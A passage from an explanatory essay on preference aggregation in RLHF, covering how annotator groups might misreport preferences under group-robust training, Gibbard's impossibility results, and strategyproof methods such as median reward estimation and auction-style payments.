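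Group Robust Preference Optimization gives annotators a different way to gain influence, because a group gains weight when its loss is high. Suppose two groups each answer two questions, and the prompt doesn't name the group. On the first question, group 1 prefers A and group 2 prefers B, each 90% of the time. On the second, both prefer the same response 90% of the time. If group 2 answers the second question at random, its loss rises and training gives it about 60% of the weight. The model's predicted preference for B on the first question then rises from 50% to 58%.

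The lie also lowers the predicted preference for the response everyone likes on the second question, from 90% to 66%. Measured by its true preferences, group 2's loss falls by 0.12 on the first question and rises by 0.16 on the second. The lie therefore benefits the group only if it cares about the first question at least a third more than the second. Fickinger and colleagues relied on this kind of natural penalty for lying. If the prompt does name the group, as Ramesh and colleagues intend, a group gains less by lying, since it mainly makes its own answers worse.

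It is unclear how often annotators would answer strategically. Contractors usually have no stake in the model's answers, and they may not know how the developer combines their choices. Users have a stronger motive, as do organizations that care how a chatbot answers political questions. The experiments in the two 2024 papers don't include strategic annotators.

### Can a method prevent misreporting?

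The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any rule that picks a definite result from three or more possible ones sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences, unless it makes one person a dictator. A language model's policy can be random, which avoids this version of the theorem. But Gibbard showed in 1977 that a random rule based only on people's rankings is strategyproof, meaning it never rewards misreporting, only if it is a lottery over rules that each either let one person decide or allow only two possible results.

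In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that existing RLHF methods, including recent ones designed for diverse preferences, aren't strategyproof, and that one strategic annotator can make the policy arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole. They also prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve only $1/k$ of the best policy's welfare, or a tenth with ten annotators.

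Their own method gives up a little strategyproofness to get a better policy. It estimates each annotator's reward parameters separately, takes the median of each parameter and trains a policy that performs well even if these estimates are somewhat too high. If three people's values for a parameter are 1, 1.2 and 1.5, the third can claim 100 without moving the median from 1.2. Under certain assumptions about the data, the method is approximately strategyproof and its policy approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow.

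Using the median to protect against people who lie about their preferences may conflict with protecting a minority. In the 80/20 example, the median reward gap is the majority's 2.2, compared with 1.05 for a pooled reward model. A small group with unusual preferences has little effect on the median, whether the group is lying or honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues measure success by total welfare, so their guarantee doesn't cover the worst-off.

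Park and colleagues instead adapt payments from auction theory, so that each annotator does best by reporting honestly. Their method doesn't ignore unusual preferences, but it requires a way to charge annotators, and the developer has to specify the welfare function that it maximizes.

A developer could also search for lies that benefit the people who tell them, and train the model so that those lies no longer help. Researchers already do this for auctions run by neural networks. An and Du warn that the search can miss the best lie, so an auction may seem to give bidders no reason to lie during training but fail against a better strategy. The same could happen with preference training, where a lie can involve thousands of comparisons.

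### Beliefs and decisions over time

Both 2024 methods treat each response as a separate decision and each group's preferences as fixed. A comparison doesn't record why someone chose a response. Two annotators may both want a child's fever to come down but disagree about whether a herbal remedy works. If half the groups in the data believe in the remedy, a model trained with the max-min method may recommend it half the time, as if the groups had different values.

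Desai and colleagues' rule would give more weight to whoever predicted the outcome correctly. This is hard to apply to a chatbot, because there is seldom a record of the outcome, such as whether a child with a fever got better. Another drawback is that someone who is wrong about fever remedies would also lose influence over questions of value. A developer might do better to separate factual questions from other questions before protecting any group, although annotators could disagree about which questions are factual.

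Groups can also take turns over time. A system that arranges a shared calendar could favour one person this week and another the next, which may suit both better than a weak compromise every week. To do this reliably, it has to remember whom it has already favoured. Neither 2024 method gives the policy this memory, although a developer could put a record of past decisions into the prompt. Changes in who uses the system also matter, as Hashimoto and colleagues showed with users who leave, but both methods train on a fixed set of groups.

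### Who sets the terms

Desai and colleagues assume that the principals agree on their starting weights before the machine acts. In MaxMin-RLHF, the developer chooses the number of clusters, the starting reward models and the KL weight, and the annotators have no say. Ramesh and colleagues also leave the choice of groups and the trade-off parameter to the developer. An and Du list how to govern such objectives as an open problem.

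Critch and Krueger's concern about races gives developers a practical reason to take consent seriously. In the 80/20 example, max-min training leaves the majority 0.51 short of what it could get from its own model, while pooled training leaves it only 0.10 short. A majority that can afford its own model therefore has more reason to leave under max-min training. If it left, the minority would have to rely on whatever model it could build.
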